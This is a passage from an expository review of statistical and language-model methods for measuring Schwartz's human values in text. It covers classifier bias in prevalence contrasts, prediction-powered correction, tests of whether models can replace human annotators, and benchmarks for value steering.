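| Default threshold | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
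| Prevalence-matched thresholds | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated averages | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted prevalence-matched counts | 2.56 | 1.60 |

Prevalence-matched counts were the most accurate for manifestos and news, with an average error of 0.62 points. They still missed two of the nine significant differences, in societal security and power: resources. The threshold tuned for macro-F1 missed only one, but partly because it exaggerated differences, such as inflating the one for stimulation from 4.8 points to 8.5.

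Calibrated averages also missed only one, but they produced five false alarms among the ten values with no significant difference. The researchers judged significance by repeatedly resampling whole documents, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of documents but not whether the classifier favours one group. If the classifier's errors push the measured difference between the groups in one direction, adding documents only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

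Adjusted counts made the contrasts 2.6 to 3.9 times too large, depending on the version. The 3.9 came from a method that reweights the classifier's probabilities until they agree with the prevalence they imply. Ordinary adjusted counts turned a difference of 10.2 points for universalism: concern into 30.4.

### When two errors cancel

The classifier's error rates for universalism: concern differed between manifestos and news, which helps explain what went wrong. It found 55% of the manifesto sentences with the value but only 41% of the news sentences with it. It also wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without the value, compared with 2.8% of the news sentences without it.

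Putting these rates into the earlier example, with true prevalences of 14% and 6%, gives:

| | Manifestos | News | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 7.7% | 2.5% | 5.2 points |
| False labels | 7.0% | 2.6% | 4.3 points |
| Measured prevalence | 14.7% | 5.1% | 9.6 points |

The measured contrast of 9.6 points is fairly close to the true 8, but nearly half of it comes from false labels. The classifier misses many sentences that express the value, which shrinks the contrast, but it also assigns far more false labels in manifestos, which enlarges it.

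Forman's correction then makes the result worse, because it undoes a shrinkage that the false labels had already offset. If manifestos supply 10% of the sentences, roughly their share in ValuesML, the pooled error rates are close to those for news, and TPR − FPR is about 0.406. Dividing 9.6 by 0.406 gives a contrast of about 24 points, three times the true one.

The same thing happened with other values. Across the nineteen values, the more a value's frequency in manifestos exceeded its frequency in news, the more often the classifier flagged it by mistake in manifestos, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This may be because manifestos that often appeal to a value also discuss related subjects in sentences that don't appeal to it. For example, a manifesto that promises to help the poor will probably also have sentences about benefit rates, which contain many of the same words.

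The prevalence-matched counts were therefore accurate only because two errors cancelled, and those errors might not cancel in another collection. Measuring the error rates separately for manifestos and news removed the bias on average, but there were too few annotated sentences to measure the rates precisely. The resulting estimates were so noisy that this method detected none of the nine significant differences.

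### Differences between languages

The errors did not cancel when Yeste and Rosso compared the nine languages. Comparing 36 pairs of languages on nineteen values gives 684 contrasts, of which 126 are significant in the expert labels. Prevalence-matched counts shrank the contrasts by about 40% and detected only 49% of the 126 significant ones.

One likely reason is that the annotation teams had different labeling habits, but the classifier received only English text, most of it machine-translated. That text may not show which team labeled it, in which case the classifier predicts something between the teams' habits and makes the languages look more alike. Card and Smith's assumption that a text would get the same label wherever it appeared fails here, as does Forman's.

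But the teams' overall labeling rates can't be the whole explanation. Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions when they repeated the comparison using each value's share of all the value mentions in a language, which removes the effect of a team marking more sentences overall. The teams may still have disagreed about which value a sentence expressed, and the classifier may have missed real differences between the texts.

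Separate teams of experts did the marking for the language comparisons, so "accurate" there means close to what each team would have marked. An accurate method may therefore not show how much the texts themselves differ.

### A difference with the wrong sign

None of the trained classifiers reversed the direction of a clear difference between two groups of texts, but a language model did. Yeste and Rosso tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024. Of the four models that could run on their graphics card, it had scored highest on the validation data. They gave it labeled examples and asked which values each sentence expressed.

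Gemma found 86% too many value mentions. When another model first removed sentences that seemed to express no value, Gemma still found 61% too many. A version of Gemma fine-tuned on the training labels found 54% too few. In all three cases, the count for each of the nineteen values was off by more than chance could explain.

Stimulation, the value of excitement, novelty and challenge, had the most serious error:

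| Sentences with stimulation | Manifestos | News | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 6.9% | 2.1% | +4.8 points |
| Gemma, with the first filter | 1.7% | 4.9% | −3.2 points |

A researcher who relied on Gemma would conclude that news appeals to stimulation more than manifestos do. If its error rates were the same for both groups, Gemma could produce this result only by flagging sentences without the value more often than sentences with it. Given the figures, Gemma can have found at most a quarter of the manifesto sentences that appeal to stimulation, and more than half of its stimulation labels in news must have been wrong.

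The model may have used an everyday idea of excitement, which would fit a news story about a festival better than a manifesto's call for innovation. The reversal also appeared on the validation data and without the first filter, so it probably wasn't a quirk of the test documents. But Yeste and Rosso ran the model once, with one set of examples, and a different set might have changed the result. Current models are also far more capable, so the size of these errors doesn't show how well they would count values.

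Correcting the labels with Forman's formula brought the fine-tuned version's total within 10% of the correct number of mentions, but it didn't make Gemma's contrasts as accurate as the trained classifier's plain counts.

### Correcting each group with its own labels

If the classifier makes different errors in each group, researchers can measure its average error in each group and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for doing this, which builds on older techniques from survey statistics. For a prevalence, the estimate is

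θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*)

The first sum covers *N* unannotated texts, and *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) is the classifier's output for each. The second covers *n* annotated texts, each with both a classifier output *f*(*Xᵢ*) and a human label *Yᵢ*. The first part of the formula is the classifier's estimate, and the second is its average error, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier.

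Here is the calculation for the earlier example, with invented results for a sample of annotated sentences from each group:

| Step | Manifestos | News |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply the classifier to all the unlabeled sentences | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| 2. Apply it to the annotated sentences | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 3. Find the annotators' share in the same sentences | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| 4. Subtract step 3 from step 2 to get the average error | −2.5 points | +1.6 points |
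| 5. Subtract the error from step 1 | 13.8% | 6.1% |

The corrected contrast is 7.7 points, close to the true 8. The classifier's counts gave 3.6, and the annotated sentences alone would give 7.2. The classifier need not be accurate or make the same errors in both groups, but the basic method requires the annotated texts to be a random sample of the same kind of text as the rest. For example, annotations of manifestos from 2010 may not correct a classifier's errors on manifestos from 2026.

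Why use the classifier at all, if the annotated sentences already give an unbiased answer? Card and Smith advise researchers who can sample from the collection they want to measure to label a random sample and report the result. The difficulty is that rare categories need large samples. Forman calculated that someone would have to read about 1,500 items to estimate a prevalence of 4% to within one point either way. A good classifier reduces this work, because its errors vary less from text to text than the labels themselves do. The 95% confidence interval shows the effect:

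θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

With many unlabeled texts, the second term is tiny, so the interval's width depends mainly on how much the classifier's errors vary.

A weak classifier can make the interval wider than the human labels alone would. In the news half of the example, the classifier misclassifies about 7.7% of sentences, so the variance of its errors is about 0.077. The human labels have a variance of 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. Using the classifier would therefore add noise, even with unlimited unlabeled text.

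A later version of the method avoids this by giving the classifier a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents it as

θ̂ = (λ/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − λ*f*(*Xᵢ*))

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a suitable λ never gives a higher variance than the human labels alone. In the news example, the best λ is about 0.36 and reduces the variance by 16%. For manifestos, it is about 0.54 and reduces the variance by 24%. These calculations treat sentences as independent, though sentences from the same article tend to express the same values.

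Calibrated probabilities have a similar effect. In the example, a news sentence that the classifier flags has a 39% chance of expressing the value, and one that it doesn't flag has a 3% chance. Using these probabilities instead of 1 and 0 gives the classifier the same weight of 0.36. This may help explain why Yeste and Rosso got better results when they corrected calibrated averages than when they corrected counts:

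| Estimate for each language | Average error, all 684 contrasts | Clear differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-matched counts | 1.29 points | 49% |
| Annotated documents alone | 1.34 points | 74% |
| Counts with prediction-powered correction | 1.00 points | 68% |
| Calibrated averages with prediction-powered correction | 0.94 points | 86% |

Most of the rise from 49% to 86% comes from having annotated documents in each language, since using those documents alone, without a classifier, detects 74% of the clear differences. Recalibrating the classifier separately for each language worked just as well as the prediction-powered correction. Some of the improvement may also come from adjusting to each team's habits. If a team marks a value unusually often, its annotated documents raise the estimate for that language and bring it closer to the test labels, which the same team made. A study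 in which one team coded every group might gain less.

The correction did not help for manifestos and news, where the counts were already accurate. Its average error there was 0.76 points, compared with 0.62 for the counts, though the validation set had only 56 manifestos from which to estimate the classifier's errors.

Researchers have used prediction-powered inference well beyond the study of values. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes uses that range from estimating how common a disease is to comparing language models by their average human ratings. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) applies it to counting hate crimes, where nearly all texts are negative examples, as they are for most values.

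### How many annotated documents?

The 86% figure is for 523 annotated documents (about 58 per language). With 200 documents (about 22 per language), the corrected averages were about as accurate as plain counts over all the language contrasts and found more of the clear differences (60% against 51%). With 50 documents (about six per language), they were less accurate than plain counts. Yeste and Rosso therefore recommend the method for studies with about 20 or more annotated documents in every group. The 200 documents contained about 5,700 sentences, so annotating enough text to compare many groups is still a lot of work.

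With fewer documents, researchers can measure how much contrasts shrink and divide the observed contrast by that factor. In the first example, dividing 3.6 points by 0.45 gives 8 again. Unlike Forman's correction, this method uses the shrinkage found in real comparisons, so it allows for errors that partly cancel. Yeste and Rosso estimated the shrinkage of contrasts between languages fairly well from as few as 25 documents in total.

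The correction brought the language contrasts to about the right size on average, raising the slope from 0.58 to 0.90. It also reduced the average error for the clear differences from 2.25 to 1.83 points. But dividing by a number below 1 enlarges random errors, and over all 684 contrasts the average error rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points.

A study with no annotated documents in a language can borrow the shrinkage measured in others, but this is risky for any single comparison. When Yeste and Rosso left out one language at a time and corrected its contrasts using the other languages, the contrasts were the right size on average, but those involving French were only about half as large as they should have been, and those involving Hebrew were more than 50% too large. The shrinkage also has to come from the same kind of comparison. When they divided the differences between manifestos and news by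 the shrinkage measured between languages, the differences became 48% too large.

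## Can large language models replace human coders?

Researchers often justify using a language model to label texts by arguing that it codes as well as a person. That claim can refer to different standards, and a model can meet one but fail another. Researchers may mean that the model matches an individual's labels as well as another person would, or that it predicts the average of several people's labels better than one person does. They may also compare it with experts. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, cite earlier research in which models agreed with experts on social media posts as much as the experts agreed with one another.

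Suppose ten people rate how strongly a post expresses tradition, from 0 to 6. Eight give it 0 and two give it 6, so the average is 1.2. Each of the eight is 1.3 points from the average of the other nine people, and each of the two is 5.3 points away, so the average annotator error is 2.1. A model that rates the post 0 is only 1.2 points from the group's average. Its error is smaller than the average annotator's, even though it misses an appeal to tradition that two of the ten people rated 6.

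### Predicting the average

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, made this kind of comparison for a system that lets people reorder their X feeds by value. GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 on Schwartz's nineteen values, using a prompt with definitions and two posts hand-coded by the researchers. The researchers tested it on about 4,500 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected, each rated by at least four people.

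| Distance from the average rating | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.45 | 1.74 |

The second measure gives large errors more weight, so GPT-4o's advantage on it suggests it made fewer extreme mistakes than people. GPT-4o's mean absolute error was larger than a person's for only three values: stimulation, achievement and personal security. The paper's text lists hedonism instead of personal security, but its table shows GPT-4o doing better than people on hedonism.

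By contrast, when Epstein and colleagues compared rankings, GPT-4o matched individuals less closely than other people did, so it does better than a person by one standard but not by the other.

When people disagree a lot, a labeller can also easily beat a person at predicting the average rating. Suppose six people rate each post, and real differences between posts account for only 20% of the variation in their ratings. A labeller that gave every post the overall average rating would then have a root mean squared error about 40% smaller than a person's. GPT-4o's error was 17% smaller than a person's. Comparing GPT-4o with such a labeller would show how much of its advantage comes from the content of the posts.

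An experiment with 141 X users provides better evidence that the labels are useful. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed each user two versions of their own feed, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They always recognised the feeds ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance with those ranked by interpersonal conformity.

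This experiment required less accuracy than a study of how common a value is. The system only had to find the top 20 of roughly 270 posts, so mistakes further down the feed didn't matter. Mistakes in the middle of the range would affect an estimate of what share of posts appeal to tradition, for example.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Researchers sometimes run the same prompt several times and report how well the answers agree. This measures how stable the answers are, not whether they are correct. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) first had posts from VKontakte, a Russian social network, coded for whether they expressed any value at all. Three runs of ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, agreed with a kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.53 for experts and 0.44 for crowdworkers. But measured against the experts' majority label, ChatGPT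 and the crowdworkers had the same F1 of 0.65.

ChatGPT and the crowdworkers made different mistakes, however. ChatGPT often found values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases, while the crowdworkers missed values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoying life. Milkova and Rudnev got better labels by keeping ChatGPT's label unless all the crowdworkers agreed that the post expressed no value.

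They then had GPT-4 label posts for Schwartz's ten original values, five times each. For each value, three experts also labeled 200 posts. The table compares GPT-4's labels with the experts' majority, depending on how many of the five runs had to find the value for the label to count.

| Runs that had to find the value | Labels assigned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 735 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
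| At least 4 | 561 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| All 5 | 371 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The precision and recall for each value imply that the experts' majority assigned about 350 labels. A simple majority of GPT-4's runs assigned more than twice as many. Requiring all five runs to agree gave a total close to the experts' total but the lowest F1, so the best setting for labeling individual posts is again not the best for counting. Even then, GPT-4 miscounted single values, finding universalism in 35 posts instead of 14 and conformity in 10 instead of 22.

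Some of GPT-4's extra labels may be reasonable readings, because the experts' kappa on these posts was only 0.30. In a second round, three new experts labeled 1,000 posts and could assign several values to each. Their kappa was 0.60, but GPT-4's F1 was still only 0.53. Milkova and Rudnev point out that GPT-4 tended to differ from the experts on values where the experts also differed from one another, such as conformity. Hedonism is an exception, because the experts agreed on it fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but GPT-4 scored 0.34.

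GPT-4 also leaned towards openness to change. In about 10% of the posts that experts assigned to conservation or self-transcendence, it chose openness instead. For example, experts read "I follow a healthy lifestyle" as an appeal to conservation because they linked health with the fear of illness. GPT-4 seems to have associated such posts with fitness or self-improvement.

A classifier trained on these labels has the same problem. Milkova and Rudnev trained one that scored 0.71 against GPT-4's labels for new posts, but only 0.53 against the experts'. A researcher who had tested it only on GPT-4's labels would have overestimated how well it matched the experts.

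### Calibrating a model against experts

In a later paper, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), Milkova and Rudnev tried to correct such errors by "calibrating" the prompt. They compared a model's labels with those of experts, analysed the errors, revised the prompt and repeated the process. If a model keeps treating health as self-improvement, for example, the new prompt could state that a wish to stay healthy counts as security. Unlike Platt scaling, this kind of calibration doesn't adjust probabilities.

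They also used the recurring errors to decide which labels experts should check while the model annotated the full collection. This is much cheaper than having experts check every label, but it can miss kinds of error that didn't appear in the sample.

Calibration reduced misattributions and brought the labels closer to the experts'. Models still interpreted the values differently from one another, so a prompt that works for one may not work for another. Milkova and Rudnev argue that a text can have several plausible readings, but that theory-based definitions can rule some out. Narrowing the readings helps when a study needs a single standard, but calibration also moves the model towards the readings of one group of experts.

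### Which values do models confuse?

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model had to name the value a text expressed most clearly, followed by two alternatives.

Two other models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the reference labels. ValueLlama labeled about 70,600 texts, and GPT-4.1-mini relabeled 43,165 of them. The researchers kept the third on which both models agreed, then selected the texts with the highest scores for each value. Twelve people then checked the result, with two people independently choosing a value for each text.

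At least one person chose the reference label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%. The two people chose the same value 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. So they agreed on a value other than the reference label in only about 13 of the 1,000 texts, which is good evidence that the two models weren't simply misreading the texts in the same way.

But the selection makes the test easier than ordinary coding, since it removed texts on which the two models disagreed. It may also favour models that interpret texts similarly to the two that chose the labels. And because every text had to have a value, the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a text that has none, which GPT-3.5 often failed to do.

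The researchers left one model out of their main analysis because it often failed to give a usable answer. The other twenty named the reference value first in 68% of cases and included it among their three choices in 89%. The best, Gemma-4-26B, named it first in 86%. Individual human annotators matched the reference label 78% of the time on average, so Gemma did better than the typical annotator by this measure, but other models had chosen the labels it was scored against.

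About half of the errors were between neighbouring values on the Schwartz circle, twice as many as each model's general labeling habits would produce. Many went mainly in one direction:

| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
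| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models often misread demands for fairness to everyone as kindness between individuals, but rarely made the opposite mistake. As a result, they found fewer than half of the texts about universalism. Confusing stimulation with hedonism distorts counts less, because the errors go both ways and partly cancel out.

Overall, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. GPT-4 showed the same tendency on VKontakte. Stimulation, which belongs to openness, was also one of the values on which GPT-4o did worse than people. It was the only value for which Gemma's counts reversed the difference between manifestos and news. These studies used different texts and prompts, so the tendency to overstate openness is probably not specific to one dataset.

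The rate of each error varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Errors were not noticeably more similar within model families than between them. A researcher who changes models partway through a study could therefore create a difference in values that isn't in the texts.

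### How much does the prompt matter?

Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the ten values, while the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. This may explain some of the confusion over universalism, which is a less familiar word than benevolence and whose meaning in Schwartz's theory isn't obvious from the name. A definition that mentions the welfare of all people and of nature might help. But the GPT-4o entry's low score on power: resources in the 2024 shared task suggests that definitions can't always replace examples of how annotators apply a rule.

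The order of the values might matter too. Chetvergov and colleagues always listed self-direction first and universalism last, and the models used universalism too rarely. Their design can't separate the effects of a value's position and its meaning. Shuffling the list for each text would separate them and keep any preference for early positions from always favouring the same value.

The available answers can also change the result. For *Value Faces* (2026), a model rated conversations on Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the speaker expressed the opposite of the value. In a pilot, unless the prompt included an option for values the speaker had not discussed, the models gave those values artificially low ratings, so someone who never mentioned tradition could be rated as opposing it.

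Varying the prompt is therefore a harder test of stability than repeating it. Kostina et al. (2026) had models identify the main values in twelve two-hour interviews with people in China, using several versions of the prompt. They examined whether the models' answers varied most where experts disagreed. If so, the variation could help researchers decide which texts to send to a person.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator

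*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes/no answer to whether a model is good enough to replace human coders, which can't be determined from an F1 score or a kappa. The test requires at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, compare how well the model and the omitted annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
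3. Calculate the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
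5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The basic version can pass a model that never detects a value, if the test is applied to one rare value at a time. Suppose each annotator marks tradition in 5% of sentences and the model never does. The model ties with the omitted annotator on the 95% of sentences that annotator leaves unmarked, so its score can be at most 5 percentage points lower, which is within even the smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a model on rare values should use it.

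A newer test avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw a random sample of texts with three human labels for each. They calculate alpha, replace one of the three labels with the model's, and calculate alpha again. By default, the loss in alpha may be no more than

0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

and the model passes if at least 95% of the samples meet this condition. For the argument data from 2022, where the crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, a model could lower it to about 0.44. The test doesn't require the same people to label every text, so it suits crowdsourced data. It can't be used on most of ValuesML, where texts usually had only two annotators.

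Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including several models from 2026. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset combinations. If each model could use whichever prompt worked best, the figure rose to 47%, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Adding examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 65% to 80% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 41% to 29%.

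The results depended more on the task than on the prompt. Every model passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed it on persuasion. None of the datasets uses Schwartz's values. The closest is probably Scruples, which contains moral judgements and had an alpha of 0.38 among human coders. Replacing one person's labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.45, while using GPT-5.6 Luna's instead lowered it to 0.35. This is encouraging for the best models, but judging whether someone acted wrongly is a different task from identifying the value behind a sentence.

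The direct evidence on Schwartz's values comes mostly from older or smaller models. Milkova and Rudnev's detailed comparison with experts used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the feed-ranking system used GPT-4o. Chetvergov and colleagues included newer models, but the leading ones were fairly small. A current frontier model might do much better, and a researcher who plans to use one can check by running the test on about 100 texts.

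Passing also shows only that a model can replace one annotator, not a whole team. In the earlier example, a vote among five people cut the error rate from 20% to 6%, but five runs of a model that repeats its mistakes would leave it at 20%.

A model can pass Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing human coders without capturing minority readings. They prove that the ideal judge in their test always predicts the majority vote, or the average if the labels are ratings. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group supplied most of the labels.

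When these differences matter, Omar and colleagues recommend testing the model separately against each group, which requires at least three labels per text from every group. If researchers don't know who belongs to which group, they can use a stricter version of the test that also fails a model for making the labels too consistent. In the example of the ten people rating a post for tradition, a model that always matched the eight could fail this version because it raised agreement.

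## How do benchmarks measure whether a model has been steered towards a value?

Suppose a company has steered a language model towards tradition and wants to know whether the steering worked. It could give the model a questionnaire, use a classifier or another model to assess its replies, measure its internal activations, or make it choose between two prepared answers. These tests can give different results for the same model, partly because only some of them examine the text that users would read.

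Whichever test the company uses, it needs to compare the steered model with the unsteered one. Models express some values by default, so finding tradition in a steered reply doesn't show that the steering caused it.

### Questionnaires

Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz developed for people, briefly describes a person, such as someone who cares about keeping up family customs. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale that starts at "Not like me at all". One version has 40 items for the ten original values, and another has 57 items for the nineteen refined ones.

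A respondent's raw score for a value is the average of their ratings on the descriptions that measure it. Researchers then usually subtract the respondent's average across all descriptions, because some people rate nearly every description as similar to themselves. Someone who averages 5.3 on tradition and 4.5 overall gets a score of +0.8, while someone who gives 5.3 to everything gets 0. Steered models need the same adjustment. If steering makes a model rate every description higher, its raw score for tradition will rise even if tradition has not become more important relative to its other values.

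In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community with limited resources, using prompts that emphasised or suppressed one value at a time. To measure how far they had steered the agents, they used the questionnaire and ValueBench, a 2024 benchmark that turns questionnaire items into open questions and has a language model score the answers.

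The researchers then compared the measured change in each value with what happened to the community. The population quickly collapsed when they suppressed benevolence or security, and stayed low when they emphasised power or stimulation. Changing conformity made almost no difference. Conformity may not matter much to such a community, or the prompts may have changed the agents' answers about conformity more than their actions.

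Steering can also change a model's questionnaire answers much more than its writing. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used activation steering on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers computed one set of steering vectors from the model's ordinary replies and another from its replies to prompts that told it to prioritise a value. They gave the steered model the questionnaire twice, once with fixed options and once with open questions. GPT-4o scored the answers to the open questions from 0 to 10.

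| Source of the vectors | Rise with fixed options (1–6) | Rise with open questions (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Replies to value prompts | 2.21 | 1.04 |

These are averages over ten values and five languages. The rise of 2.21 is 44% of its scale's range, while the rise of 1.04 is only 10% of its own. GPT-4o may use its scale differently, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But someone who saw only the fixed-option results would probably expect a much larger change in the model's prose.

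The fixed-option results may also slightly overstate how well the steering works, because Han and colleagues used the same questionnaire to choose where in the model to add the vectors. They chose the highest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than five points.

The two formats can even show changes in opposite directions. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the vectors from value prompts lowered the fixed-option score in Korean by 1.10 points but raised the open-question score by 0.73. At half the steering strength, both scores rose. Strong steering may have disrupted the model's ability to pick an option before it disrupted its writing.

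Researchers can also start from a survey written for another purpose. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped answers to the World Values Survey onto Schwartz's ten values to compare 106 models with about 95,000 people. They ran 150,000 queries on each model across 625 scenarios and treated its values as a distribution instead of a single point.

A model's answers to the same question can vary. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged to a tweet, each gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five runs, even with the randomness set low. A tester who asks each question only once before steering and once after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of steering.

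Most of the models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the averages, and the rest from differences in spread. The spreads are hard to compare because a country's spread comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from putting many questions to the same model. The positions also depend on which survey questions the researchers assign to each value.

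*Do LLMs Have Values?* uses such measurements to choose a steering method for each value. If a value shifts easily, a prompt or step-by-step reasoning may be enough. If it doesn't, the paper recommends further training.

### Trained classifiers

Abbo and Belpaeme scored replies instead of questionnaire answers. Wizard-Vicuna-13B, an older open model, continued each of their dialogues with the steering prompt described earlier and with an ordinary prompt that asked only for a short response. A classifier based on DeBERTa checked whether the value was present before and after the model replied. For tradition, it gave these counts:

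| Tradition | Ordinary prompt | Steering prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | 266 | 516 |
| Retained | 245 | 295 |
| Lost | 58 | 8 |
| Absent before and after | 431 | 181 |

The score for a value is

gained + retained − lost − 0.5 × absent

and Abbo and Belpaeme rescale it so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. The steering prompt raised the score for tradition from 0.54 to 0.83. Simply counting the replies with the value gives a similar picture, a rise from 51% to 81%. Averaged over all ten values, the share rose from 55% to 82%, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the full score, so the weights made little difference here.

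The ordinary prompt is an important control. On average, the classifier found a given value in 40% of the original dialogues but in 55% after an ordinary reply. Without the control, this increase would also have looked like an effect of the steering prompt.

The classifier read each reply together with the previous turn of the dialogue. This gave it some context, but a value could count as retained even if only the other speaker had expressed it.

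The classifier can label text as supporting a value, opposing it, or doing neither. Abbo and Belpaeme merged the last two labels, so a reply that ridicules tradition gets the same label as one about the weather. This is good enough to show whether a model supports tradition more often. It would work badly for testing whether a model has been steered away from tradition, because a model that attacked tradition and a model that never mentioned it would both pass.

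Self-direction improved the most, from 0.39 to 0.85, but the classifier also had its lowest macro-F1, 0.44, on this value. The 0.44 comes from ValueNet's test set, whose one-sentence scenarios are quite unlike a dialogue. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that their results depend strongly on the classifier, and they don't report human labels for the replies.

### Asking another model which reply expresses the value more

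An automatic judge can also compare two replies directly. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,000 dilemmas, each involving one of Schwartz's values without naming it, and discarded 27 after checking them by hand. For each dilemma, GPT-4o-mini compared a steered reply with an unsteered one and chose the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or called a tie. They instructed it to look at intentions and behaviour, not keywords.

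The steered replies won more often than they lost, but a win rate doesn't show how much a model has changed. A reply that is slightly more traditional than the original and a reply that talks only about tradition each count as one win. The published prompt also lists the unsteered reply first. Unless the researchers swapped the order in some comparisons, any preference the judge has for the second reply would look like an effect of steering.

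Three annotators labeled 300 items to test GPT-4o-mini, and it agreed with them 91.5% of the time. The annotators also agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.75. But when Han and colleagues repeated the dilemma test with three other models as judges, the judges' verdicts had a kappa of only 0.43 to 0.44. The researchers attribute this to the three possible verdicts, which make the task harder than a yes/no question. If the annotators answered a yes/no question, as this explanation suggests, their agreement with GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence that it can choose between two replies. The overall trends were still similar with every judge.

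The researchers also tested the vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking in the games, and steering towards benevolence reduced it. Choosing actions in a game is closer to real conduct than giving advice is, but the actions are still simulated.

### Measuring how strongly a reply expresses a value

A value-control benchmark has to test whether a value changed by the intended amount, so it needs a scale. The obvious approach is to ask a language model to rate each text. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having several models rate 10,000 texts per value from −10 (strongly against the value) to +10 (strongly for it). It compared these ratings with scores calculated from rankings, in which a model only had to put texts in order.

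| | Ratings | Scores from rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that one model scores as positive and another as negative | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with ValueNet on whether a text is for or against a value | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on which of two texts supports the value more | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Rankings are more stable, because two models can use the numbers differently and still agree on the order. But even with rankings, the models disagreed about the sign of more than a quarter of the texts.

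Kim and colleagues built a database of texts with known positions on the scale, which they call anchors. To score a new reply, a judge ranks it among five anchors spread across the scale, and does this three times with different anchors each time. If the reply consistently ranks above anchors at −8, −4 and 0 but below anchors at +4 and +8, its score should be between 0 and +4.

To calculate the score, the researchers use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each text an underlying strength θ. For two texts, the probability that the judge ranks A above B is

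P(A above B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If A and B are equally strong, the probability that the judge ranks A above B is 50%. If A is stronger by one unit, it is 73%. The researchers keep the anchors' strengths fixed, find the strength for the reply that makes the judge's rankings most probable, and convert it to the scale from −10 to +10.

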